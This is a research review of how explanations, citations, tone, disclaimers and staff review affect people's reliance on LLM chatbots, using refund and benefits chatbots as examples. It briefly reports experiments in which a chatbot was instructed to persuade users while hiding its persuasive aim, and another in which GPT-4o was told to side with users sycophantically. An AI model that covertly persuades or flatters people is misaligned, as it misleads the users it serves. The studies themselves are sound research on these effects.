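*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence on explanations and sources. In August 2024, the researchers asked 308 US adults eight hard questions, each with two possible answers. A fictional chatbot called Theta answered each question, with or without an explanation and with or without three clickable sources. The researchers had prepared Theta's responses using ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine.

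| What Theta gave | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the answer, they agreed more with wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot.

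When answers cited no sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by about 5. People rated the justification for wrong answers as highly as for right ones (about 5.5 out of 7). Explanations also made people much less interested in asking follow-up questions. For wrong answers, the share who said they were likely to ask one fell from 65% to 28%.

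These explanations were arguments for the answer and didn't necessarily describe how the model had reached it. For wrong answers, the researchers asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct. A chatbot that has picked the wrong refund rule can probably give an equally fluent explanation for it.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lived in Brazil, but its figures were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent and 83% when it was consistent. The researchers had not planned these contradictions, so other differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

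Adding sources to answers that had no explanation lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with right answers by about 6. This helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but they still followed more than two-thirds of the wrong answers.

Official chatbots usually give both an explanation and links. In this experiment, adding both to an answer raised agreement with right answers by almost 13 points but lowered agreement with wrong ones by only about 1. Which format works best depends on the chatbot's accuracy. If people behaved as they did in the experiment and the chatbot were right 90% of the time, they would end up with the right answer 74% of the time with both features, 72% with explanations alone and 69% with sources alone. If the chatbot were right only half the time, sources alone would work best, and people would end up with the right answer 53%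 of the time.

With the more accurate chatbot, people would do better by following every answer, because they would lose more by rejecting right answers than by accepting wrong ones. An organization with an accurate chatbot therefore has reason to worry about underreliance too. Explanations can still do harm, since one wrong answer about tax can cost more than several right answers save.

Some explanations let people check a chatbot's claims. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that analyzes records of website visits. When users hover over a figure, they see the steps that produced it. Compared with no explanation, this made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect claims seem less accurate in two experiments with 90 people each. An airline's chatbot could similarly show how it subtracted a fee from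 the fare to calculate a refund. However, the experiments didn't measure what people did with the claims.

### How a citation can help people check, or stop them checking

A link makes a chatbot's answer easier to check, because the passenger only has to open the page and read it instead of searching for it on the airline's website. Blanchard and colleagues think this is why sources reduce reliance on wrong answers. Explanations don't reduce it, and they may only make an answer feel complete.

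But a link can also raise people's trust without leading them to check the source. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed said a link made it seem that the chatbot "actually went in and did research". Someone who thinks this may see no need to open the page.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how citations affect trust. In March 2024, 303 people each asked ChatGPT (GPT-4) ten questions of their own. They saw answers with zero, one or five citations and rated their trust from 1 to 10. Some participants saw relevant citations, while others saw citations taken at random from earlier participants' questions. Hovering over a citation showed its web address.

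People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and five citations did no better than one. According to the paper's abstract, trust increased even when the citations were random, but the detailed results are less clear. People trusted answers with random citations significantly less than answers with relevant ones. When people had looked at a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citation.

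Participants looked at the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about 10%. Those who looked tended to trust the answer less. Ding and colleagues interpret this using the idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. Because participants chose when to look, the study cannot show whether they checked answers they already doubted or lost trust because of what they saw.

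Li and Aral's much larger experiment is stronger evidence that references raise trust even when they are invalid. Some of their AI summaries had valid references, and others had invented, broken or otherwise invalid ones. Both kinds increased trust and willingness to share by the same amount. References raised trust more among people without a college degree. The effect also varied by topic, and was significant for questions about inflation policy, for example, but not for vaccine schedules or healthcare.

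References also led people to click more and spend more time on the results, but this extra attention did not make them trust valid references more than invalid ones. The random citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment may have been easier to dismiss because their web addresses could be about something completely unrelated.

The experiment by Kim and colleagues had better results partly because its sources were real, relevant and tended to be accurate. Even then, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one, while 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Careful people may be more likely to open sources, so the sources may not explain the whole difference.

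This contrasts with what people report. In a May 2025 survey of 1,000 US chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, only 39 said they never verified answers. The survey covered all kinds of checking, such as searching the web or asking a friend, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Even people who sometimes check answers may not check an important one.

Whether a link reduces overreliance depends on how many people open it and how many of them spot the error. Suppose 100 passengers get a wrong deadline, and 70 of them would follow it if there were no link. With a link, 10 open the page, and 5 of those miss the error and follow the answer. Of the other 90, 80% follow it because the link makes it look reliable. That makes 77 people misled, compared with 70 without the link. If 40 had opened the page and 30 of those had spotted the error, only 58 would have been misled.

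People might check a chatbot's sources more often if its answers express uncertainty. In a six-person pilot by Sohn, Hong and Park, reported in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, participants checked the source 70% of the time when ChatGPT's answer began with "I'm not sure", compared with 30% when it didn't. With so few participants, this result only suggests a hypothesis for a proper experiment.

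Leaving out citations can also reduce reliance. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 29 participants said they had gone against Theta's answers when it gave no sources, and one called missing links "a red flag". If an official chatbot normally gives links but leaves them out of some correct answers, people may reject those answers.

### Warm and formal voices

A chatbot's tone might also affect whether people check its answers. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) recruited 57 people online to search for health information with a general-purpose conversational tool. Each person used a version with one of two personas, which differed in warmth and formality, and the researchers looked at source-clicking, reliance and trust.

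The researchers concluded that a chatbot's persona is a promising way to influence how often people use source pages. The persona's effect on checking and on perceived risk also depended on health literacy (how well people can find, understand and use health information), so a tone that encourages one patient to check may not encourage another.

The study averaged fewer than 30 people per persona, so it could have missed all but large effects, and it had even less power to detect how the effects varied with health literacy. The personas differed in both warmth and formality, so the study also can't show which of the two mattered. The researchers emphasize effects on checking and perceived risk, but these don't measure whether people followed more right answers or fewer wrong ones.

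Other studies suggest that a warm tone may lead people to accept more wrong answers. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people agreed with more wrong answers from the friendly version of the chatbot. The health workers in India followed far less of the wrong advice when it came in a formal official voice than when it came in a colleague's voice. Neither study shows that formality always helps. Assertive wording can also sound formal, and Degachi and colleagues cite research in which assertiveness changed how often people thought a system was wrong.

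In another cited study, people were less likely to call a health chatbot competent when it referred to professionals at a local hospital. An official chatbot that sends people to staff may therefore seem less capable, even when it is right to do so.

### When the results would apply to an official chatbot

An official chatbot that cites its organization's own pages has an advantage over the general-purpose chatbots in these experiments, because those pages usually contain the rule. But the benefits that Kim and colleagues found will carry over only if the link leads to the rule that applies to the person's case and the person finds the relevant sentence. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred sources that showed the exact passage, because these took less effort to check.

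Citations could increase trust more when they come from an official chatbot, since the same name appears on the answer and on its source. A passenger may reasonably assume that the airline's chatbot has read the airline's rules correctly. But people may also be more willing to open a page they already know. None of the experiments here compared links to an organization's own pages with links to outside ones, so we don't know which effect is larger.

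Matching a chatbot's wording to its confidence would work only if that confidence reflects whether it has found the right rule. Steyvers and colleagues tested models on exam and trivia questions answered from memory, but a model that looks up rules might be very confident in an accurate summary of the wrong page. An organization would therefore need to compare the chatbot's confidence with its accuracy on questions about the organization's rules before letting it say "I'm sure".

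People also need an alternative to relying on the chatbot's answer when it is unsure. A passenger who reads "I'm not sure, but I think you have seven days" can claim early to be safe or ask an agent. If the deadline is tonight and no agent answers the phone, the passenger may have to rely on the answer anyway.

These were controlled experiments. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that records of real conversations don't show most of the decisions people make afterward. An organization that counts clicks on its chatbot's links can learn how many people opened the rules, but not whether they understood them or changed their plans.

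## Do disclaimers make people more careful?

In most experiments, a short general warning has barely changed what people think or do. An airline might put such a warning, like "AI can make mistakes", under every answer its chatbot gives about refunds. Longer and more specific warnings lower people's trust in AI, but they usually don't clearly reduce how much a given answer influences them. The main exception is an experiment in which a one-line disclaimer helped people reject wrong advice on one of two tasks.

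None of these experiments used a working official chatbot. The closest test was BIT's "transparent" bot, which ran on a government page. It explained its limits, but the explanation made no difference to trust in AI.

### How a disclaimer is supposed to work

The most familiar disclaimer is a fixed line under the chat box, like the one in ChatGPT. Some organizations put a notice on the login page, as the German university did. Others state that the chatbot gives general information, not medical, legal or financial advice. This limits what the answers should be used for but doesn't mention that they may contain errors. A few chatbots attach a warning to particular answers, and GOV.UK Chat tells users when to check the official guidance.

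A fixed disclaimer line, a login notice and a "not advice" statement look the same whether the answer is right or wrong. They can remind people that errors happen, but users still have to work out which answers are wrong.

For a disclaimer to prevent a mistake, a passenger has to notice it, believe it, suspect that it might apply to the answer they got, and then check that answer and find the error. Suppose 100 passengers get the wrong deadline for claiming a refund. Sixty notice the disclaimer, 50 of those believe it, 15 of those wonder about this particular deadline, and 8 of those find the right rule. The disclaimer prevents only 8 of the 100 mistakes, even though 50 passengers read and believed it.

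A bigger font would not help much in this example. If all 100 passengers noticed the disclaimer and nothing else changed, it would save about 13 of them. If everyone who believed the disclaimer applied it to the deadline, it would save about 27. These numbers are invented, but the experiments suggest that real disclaimers also lose most of their effect after people have noticed them.

### Noticing a warning that contains no news

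The German researchers who compared a chatbot with a scientist on sunscreen had tested a disclaimer in an earlier study, in October 2023. They showed 508 adults the same kind of conversation with the fictional ChatAI, and some participants first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its answers might be of poor quality. This disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

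One possible reason is that people missed the disclaimer. In the study, 55% of participants failed a question about what they had read on the chatbot's sources. But the disclaimer made no real difference among those who passed, either. The information was also accurate and the topic uncontroversial, so readers had little reason to look for errors.

A newer experiment shows more clearly that noticing a disclaimer is not enough to make people more careful. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults talk to the same GPT-5.6 chatbot, which argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). Some participants saw a card and a banner labeling the chatbot as AI. Others saw these labels and the chatbot's instructions, which were to argue for the policy using facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade.

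| What participants saw | Average shift toward the policy (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label had no effect on persuasion, even though 97.8% of people who saw only the label remembered it. It probably told them nothing new, since 98% to 99% of participants in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. The instructions, which did tell participants something new, halved the AI's persuasive effect.

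An "AI can make mistakes" line probably has the same problem as the AI label, because most users already believe what it tells them. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults, in which 70% thought that generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes and only 2% thought it never did.

An airline could disclose something less obvious, such as that it had told its chatbot to offer vouchers before refunds, but it might lose some goodwill. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, people who saw the instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. An organization that worries about its reputation therefore has a reason to prefer a vague disclaimer.

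### Less trust, but much the same influence

Some warnings change how people see a chatbot. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take the user's side. One group saw no banner above the chat, and a second saw one stating that the chatbot was AI. A third group also read that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth read all of this plus a warning that such agreement could harm relationships and well-being.

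The plain AI banner had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their inclination to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But the warnings did not noticeably change how convinced people were that they had been in the right, or make them more willing to apologize or make amends.

Ibrahim and colleagues worry that such labels offer a false sense of protection, but their results don't rule out a small benefit. They had set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect worth detecting, and the margins of error include a reduction of up to 0.20 in how right people felt. Flattery may also be a harder case for labels than a refund deadline, because people want to believe it and have no official page to check whether they were in the right.

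*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split with factual claims. In the first experiment, 603 US adults read an article and then rated statements about trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. Most read a one-sided article defending the idea, which the researchers had produced with ChatGPT 3.5. This article made readers agree more with the idea, whether the byline named ChatGPT or a person.

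After reading the article, some participants saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer advising them to check important information. It didn't change their general trust in AI or their agreement with the article's claims. Others read a 174-word passage before the article about why AI gets things wrong. This lowered their trust in AI, but the article influenced them about as much as the other participants.

A second experiment with 620 people used an article that contained invented experts and statistics. A longer passage about AI's weaknesses again lowered trust without significantly reducing the article's influence. A 77-word correction, which described the article as misleading and listed criticisms of the theory, did reduce its influence. However, the two effects did not differ significantly, so the correction may not work better than the passage. Only people who got both ended up close to those who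 had never read the misleading claims.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers of the passage doubted AI in general but didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with the article. Similarly, a passenger who knows that chatbots make mistakes still doesn't know what the deadline is. A correction would give the passenger the right deadline, but the organization can write one only after it has found the error.

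The experiments used articles rather than conversations, and measured opinions that participants had no reason to act on. They still show that general trust in AI is a poor measure of whether a warning has worked.

### Doubt without a plan

More detailed warnings about health advice also lowered trust without making people surer of what to do. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) showed 500 US adults five scripted health conversations, with answers that ChatGPT had written in January 2026. Everyone saw the usual one-line disclaimer under the chat. Before the conversations, most participants also went through cards that each described a risk and gave an example of a bad answer. Some cards covered risks of AI in general and others covered risks specific to health. Some participants also read an explanation of how language models work.

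Trust in AI for health information averaged 3.13 out of 5 with the disclaimer alone and 2.73 with the cards. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones, while the explanations of how models work made no clear difference. But people who saw the cards were no more confident about deciding when to use AI for health questions (3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.97 for the disclaimer alone).

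Everyone saw the disclaimer, so the experiment can't show whether it had any effect. The experiment also measured only attitudes. Participants never had to accept or reject right or wrong answers, so the results can't show whether the lower trust was an improvement. The cards required far more attention than a line under a chat box, because participants had to rate each card's importance and say whether they already knew the information.

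The participants' comments help explain why their confidence didn't rise. Many concluded that they should be cautious and verify important information, but few described what they would verify or how. Some thought the risks applied mainly to other people. One worried about others but wrote that the risks were not "of large concern to me personally".

In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 890 people gave usable answers to an open question about checking AI results, and 75% of them described doing so at least some of the time. These are self-reports, and people check much less in experiments. Also, 11% described checking when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, which would catch an absurd refund but not a wrong deadline that seemed plausible.

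Even if a one-line disclaimer makes people doubt a chatbot's answer, it doesn't give them the knowledge they need to find the error. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who knew more about chatbots were more likely to answer correctly when the chatbot was wrong. Someone whose knowledge was one standard deviation above average had about 1.5 times the odds of answering correctly as an average participant.

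### What people did when they had to choose

Two experiments tested whether a disclaimer changed people's decisions, and they reached different results.

The first study, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students read feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, that argued for the other. The researchers randomly assigned students to read it with or without a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students could then change their diagnosis.

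The warning made no detectable difference. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with it and 15.3% without it. In both cases, they gave the advice about half the average weight found in earlier research on advice-taking, so there was little reliance for the warning to reduce. Members of the public who have no first answer of their own may rely on advice much more.

The result is also less conclusive than the paper's title suggests. The margin of error is wide enough that the warning could have halved the odds of a student changing their mind or more than doubled them. The researchers also wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so a change of mind was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. The experiment can therefore show whether the warning changed how often students followed the advice, but not whether it helped them follow good advice and reject bad advice.

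One result suggests that the warning may have made students think more carefully. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of those who didn't see it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports the more encouraging experiment. The researchers gave 400 US adults two hard reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to count by eye. Participants answered, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again, with a small bonus for correct answers. The advice was chosen so that about half of it was good and half was bad.

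For some participants, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the chatbot might not know their full situation. The table covers cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer. On the jar task, people counted as following the advice if they moved their answer more than halfway toward it.

| | No disclaimer | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| LSAT: followed good advice | 66% | 71% |
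| LSAT: followed bad advice | 56% | 44% |
| Jars: followed good advice | 80% | 74% |
| Jars: followed bad advice | 61% | 53% |

On the LSAT questions, the plain one-sentence disclaimer led people to follow good advice 1.62 times as often as bad advice, up significantly from 1.17 times without it. Bo and colleagues also tried highlighting the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, and giving arguments for an answer without stating it. Both made people reject more bad LSAT advice, but neither significantly improved the ratio of good to bad advice followed.

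This is real but fragile evidence that a disclaimer can help people tell good advice from bad. The improvement was barely significant (p = 0.04), was one of many comparisons, and didn't appear on the jar task. The disclaimer also didn't significantly increase the share of LSAT questions that people answered correctly in the end.

The setting probably helped too. Everyone had to work out their own answer first, and Bo and colleagues note that this can itself make people think harder. The researchers had asked participants not to look anything up, so the disclaimer must have worked by making them reconsider the argument. That can work for a logic puzzle, but a passenger can't deduce an airline's deadline and would have to check the rules.

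The two experiments don't necessarily contradict each other. The medical students already gave the AI's advice little weight, and they had no way to find a right answer. The people answering LSAT questions followed more than half of the bad advice, but they could find the flaw in an argument by rereading it. A disclaimer may help most when people rely too much on a chatbot and can check its answer on the spot.

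### Can a disclaimer make people trust a chatbot more?

Todkar (2026) argues in *The Transparency Trap* that AI disclaimers can create overconfidence, because a chatbot that admits it can be wrong might seem more honest and therefore more believable.

The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Fifty-two people, most of them highly educated, gave 378 sets of ratings for short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and others had one in small print, in bold or at the top. Placement didn't significantly affect how much people thought the disclaimer had influenced them. The claim about honesty rests on comments, such as one participant's remark that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. Todkar reports average trust for each topic but doesn't compare trust with and without a disclaimer, which would be needed to support a claim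 about overconfidence.

The larger experiments show no sign that disclaimers often raise trust. The sunscreen disclaimer and the one on the economics article had no significant effect in either direction, and the explicit warnings about flattery lowered trust. Some people may well read a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, but nobody has shown that this outweighs its effect on everyone else.

A more likely problem for official chatbots is that the organization contradicts its own warning. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the organization posting the disclaimer also advertises the chatbot. If an airline promotes its chatbot as reliable, passengers may assume that someone has already checked the answers, despite the small disclaimer under the chat box.

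### Getting used to the warning

People tend to stop noticing warnings that appear constantly and rarely matter. Bo and colleagues call this alarm fatigue and caution that their disclaimer might lose its effect over time. If a chatbot shows the same disclaimer under every answer and is right nine times in ten, the disclaimer usually appears under a correct answer, and a regular user learns that nothing bad happens when they ignore it.

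None of the experiments here followed people long enough to measure this, and most lasted a single session. Todkar reports signs of "banner blindness", in which people overlook a notice because they are used to seeing notices in that place. But the evidence for this is a difference of 0.01 points. For the paragraphs about AI, people rated the influence of a disclaimer at the top at 3.11 out of 5, and the influence of no disclaimer at 3.12.

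Strangely, some people reported being influenced by a disclaimer that wasn't there. Similarly, in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 29.5% of the people who saw no AI label remembered seeing one. These labels are now so common that people seem to assume they have seen them. That fits with habituation, and it is a reason to distrust studies that simply ask people whether a warning affected them.

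Disclaimers could work better on official chatbots than on general-purpose ones. Bo and colleagues expect them to work best for new users and for chatbots that people use only occasionally, and a passenger may ask an airline's chatbot about a refund only once a year. But that passenger may have seen nearly the same disclaimer on ChatGPT earlier that day.

In their survey, Kelley and colleagues showed people sample notices and let them highlight the phrases they found helpful or unhelpful. People liked "Verify the results" about four times as often as they disliked it, but liked "AI can make mistakes" only about 1.5 times as often as they disliked it. The researchers advise against repeating vague warnings to regular users and suggest clear instructions for checking instead. Some respondents wanted to know exactly how to check, and one objected that "having to check the results seems to defeat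 the purpose of AI".

This shows which wording people like, which may not be the wording that works. The health workers in India, for example, preferred the chatbot that misled them most. Several of the researchers also work for Google, which makes chatbots and has a commercial interest in notices that don't put users off. Still, an instruction such as "check the deadline on the refunds page before you cancel" gives people something to do, and it seems unlikely to work worse than a reminder of what they already know.

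### Why organizations might keep them anyway

Disclaimers cost almost nothing, so even a small benefit could justify them. If a line under the chat box stopped one passenger in a hundred from missing a deadline, it would spare many of a large airline's customers a loss, even though an experiment with a few hundred people would almost certainly be too small to detect the effect.

The failed experiments also don't rule out that people learn from warnings slowly. People may ignore a warning the first ten times, then remember it when an answer matters or when they find an error and need to decide whether it was a fluke. Blanchard's co-authors and others reasonably call the evidence on general warnings weak and mixed, but most of it comes from people who saw a warning once, in a study where mistakes had little consequence for them. Bo and colleagues cite research in a more natural setting, a classroom,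 where disclaimers reduced students' reliance on wrong guidance from a language model.

In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people who knew least about language models trusted them most when they had seen only the standard disclaimer, and the detailed cards lowered this group's trust the most. The cards also made people who already understood AI feel more confident about when to use it. A warning that does not help the average user may therefore still help someone trying a chatbot for the first time.

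Even if most users ignore a disclaimer, an organization that knows its chatbot makes mistakes arguably owes them that information. Whether the disclaimer also protects the organization when someone acts on a wrong answer is a separate legal question.

### When a warning makes people reject right answers

Even if a disclaimer makes people more careful, it could leave them worse off. People who can't tell right answers from wrong ones will rely less on both, as they do with hedged wording.

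The jar task shows how this could happen. With the disclaimer, people followed less of the bad advice but also less of the good. Neither change was statistically significant, but if passengers reacted the same way to a chatbot that was right 90 times out of 100, they would follow about five fewer right answers and about one fewer wrong one. The disclaimer would then be worthwhile only if following a wrong answer did them roughly seven times as much harm as ignoring a right one. If they instead reacted as people did on the LSAT questions, they would follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so the disclaimer would clearly help.

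This drawback grows as a chatbot becomes more accurate, but the experiments tend not to show it. About half of the advice in the LSAT and jar tasks was bad, and participants in several other studies saw only misleading or one-sided material, so any drop in reliance looked like an improvement.

The harm from rejecting a right answer also depends on what people do next. A passenger who doubts a correct deadline loses a minute by checking the refunds page, or forty minutes by waiting for an agent. If they give up on a valid claim, they lose the refund. Someone about to give a house to their sister, on the other hand, is better off spending an hour checking the tax rules than risking an unexpected bill. All of these people see the same disclaimer under the chat box, even though some have more to gain from checking than others.

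## Do trained staff catch an official chatbot's mistakes?

The best test of whether staff catch a chatbot's mistakes suggests that they catch fewer than many organizations expect. These organizations plan to have staff use the chatbot before the public does. An airline, for example, could give its refund chatbot to its own agents first, expecting an agent who knows the rules to correct a wrong deadline before a passenger hears it.

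In that test, Los Angeles caseworkers gave many more right answers with a good chatbot than without one. But when a suggestion was wrong, they usually gave a wrong answer, even on questions that most of their colleagues could answer without help. They also ignored many correct suggestions. The suggestions were simulated and the caseworkers couldn't look anything up, so the test measures how well staff spot errors from their own knowledge.

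### Why organizations start with staff

Organizations have good reasons to give a chatbot to staff first, because staff know the subject and can ask a client for a missing detail. Code for America, a nonprofit, is working with Anthropic on tools that help benefits caseworkers with tasks such as answering difficult policy questions. An applicant who prefers a caseworker to a chatbot may therefore still get the chatbot's answer.

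The British charity Citizens Advice uses an assistant called Caddy to draft answers for its advisers, and supervisors review the drafts before advisers receive them. The government's artificial intelligence incubator developed the tool with local branches of the charity, and concludes in its case study *Caddy* that "humans-in-the-loop" reduce the risk from hallucinations. In early results from a randomized trial, 80% of the drafts were good enough to pass on without changes, and advisers with access to Caddy were more likely to resolve a client's problem.

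Reviewers saw nothing to correct 80% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how often the drafts were right, because any errors they missed would raise it.

Automation bias may lead reviewers to miss errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It can make people act on bad advice, or overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. The report adds that the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, so findings from one group of staff may not apply to another.

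### The caseworker experiment

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organizations between May and July 2025. These caseworkers help people apply for benefits but don't decide who gets them. They had about four years of experience on average, and few specialize in any one program because they cover a dozen or more.

Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program. One question was whether a cash gift from a client's relative counted as income. The researchers made the questions hard on purpose by basing them on errors that auditors had found in real cases. Guessing would have produced a score of 20% to 25%.

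A control group of 31 caseworkers saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each one. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, using instructions from a real chatbot for caseworkers built by Nava, a company that makes digital services for governments. They chose the most helpful right answer for each question and, where the models had produced one, the most plausible wrong answer. This let them set each caseworker's chatbot to an accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%. The results remain useful as models improve because they show how staff respond to a given level of accuracy.

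The table groups the ten accuracy levels into three bands. The third column shows the score each group would have got by copying every suggestion, calculated from the number of people at each level.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers | Score from copying every suggestion | Caseworkers' actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | n/a | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 63% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 87% | 73% |
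| 96–100% | 51 | 98% | 76% |

The best chatbots raised caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points and the worst raised it by 8, which is a large benefit for clients. But in all three bands, caseworkers scored lower than the chatbot. If they were good at filtering errors, they should have scored higher, because they would have kept its right answers and corrected some of its wrong ones.

### When the suggestion was wrong

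Gosciak and colleagues measured the effect of wrong suggestions using the 35 questions for which at least some caseworkers had seen one. They sorted these questions by how well the control group had done on them.

| Questions | Number | Right with no suggestion | Right after a right suggestion | Right after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium | 11 | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
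| Hard | 20 | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All | 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions. The researchers describe the fall as about two-thirds, but the averages in the table give 60%. If 100 caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion on an easy question, about 25 would have got it wrong anyway, 45 would get it wrong because of the suggestion, and 30 would still get it right.

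On hard questions, a wrong suggestion lowered caseworkers' scores by only about 9 points, because most of them didn't know the answer to begin with and could hardly be expected to catch the error. Errors on easy questions are more worrying, because an organization would count on its staff to notice them.

Caseworkers had particular trouble with rules that apply only to certain clients. For example, only clients who are over 60 or disabled can deduct the cost of traveling to a medical appointment. Four questions in each test depended on such rules. Caseworkers answered 33% of these questions correctly unaided, 68% after a correct suggestion and 7% after an incorrect one.

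Caseworkers also couldn't tell how good their chatbot was. Afterwards they estimated what share of its suggestions had been right, and the correlation between their estimates and the actual share was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With 94 people, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.24, which would still be weak. The caseworkers never learned the correct answers, so they had little besides their own knowledge to judge by.

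How often caseworkers agreed with the chatbot didn't vary significantly with its accuracy either. It depended more on the person, since those who had often agreed with earlier suggestions were more likely to agree with the next one. Caseworkers' years of experience were only weakly related to their scores.

Training may have helped the health workers in India reject wrong advice, but the caseworkers' knowledge was spread across many programs. Only about 6% of the caseworkers were very familiar with the material in the questions.

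Staff may do better at work than in this test, where the researchers asked them not to use Google, policy manuals or other chatbots, and the suggestions came without citations. No client would suffer from a wrong answer, and 37% of the caseworkers failed a question that checked whether they were reading carefully. But inattention doesn't seem to explain the main result, because a wrong suggestion on an easy question lowered accuracy even more among those who passed the check, from 79% to 24%.

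### When staff ignored good suggestions

The experiment also found a lot of underreliance. Nineteen caseworkers had a chatbot that was always right, so they could have answered every question correctly by copying it. On hard questions, caseworkers whose suggestions were all right scored 65% on average, compared with 22% in the control group. They still got about a third of these questions wrong, even though the chatbot had given them the right answer.

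Caseworkers' scores rose with the chatbot's accuracy up to about 80%, then began to fall behind it. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". Given how accurate chatbots may become, they consider caseworkers not using good suggestions a much larger problem than wrong suggestions. The numbers support this for a very accurate chatbot. If 44 of its 45 suggestions are right, at most one of a caseworker's mistakes can come from following it.

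"Plateau" may be too strong a word, however. On the 35 questions in the table, replacing a wrong suggestion with a right one raised accuracy by about 54 points. If that holds generally, each extra right suggestion adds about half a right answer, however accurate the chatbot already is. A straight line with that slope fits the three bands fairly well, because the 17 people in the middle band are too few to show a clear bend. With or without a plateau, users' accuracy rises by less than the chatbot's.

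The researchers think the main cause is a lack of trust, which is plausible, although the caseworkers didn't think badly of the chatbot. On average they believed 76% of its suggestions were right, when the true figure was about 86%, and three-quarters of them found it very or extremely helpful. Some may have been confident in a wrong belief about the rules. Telling staff how accurate the chatbot is could help, since these caseworkers had no way of knowing.

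### How accurate does the chatbot need to be?

These results can be used to estimate the accuracy at which a chatbot stops hurting staff and starts helping them. The calculation is this reference's own and doesn't appear in the paper. If p is the share of the chatbot's suggestions that are right, staff break even when

p × (accuracy after a right suggestion) + (1 − p) × (accuracy after a wrong one) = unaided accuracy

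For easy questions, that gives p = (75 − 29.7) ÷ (85.4 − 29.7), or about 81%. The break-even point is 56% for medium questions and 17% for hard ones.

A chatbot that is right on 75% of easy questions would make staff slightly worse at them, even though staff also score 75% on their own. Staff already know most of the answers, so right suggestions can't help much, while each wrong one can lower their score a lot. On hard questions, staff get few answers right alone, so wrong suggestions can't lower their score much.

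The 17% doesn't mean that such a poor chatbot would be acceptable, because staff using it would still get more than three-quarters of hard questions wrong, as they did alone. The figure is low mostly because staff did so badly without help, and at work they would have other kinds of help. If a policy manual let them answer half of the hard questions correctly, and they responded to the chatbot as they did in the experiment, the chatbot would have to be right about 68% of the time to be worth using instead.

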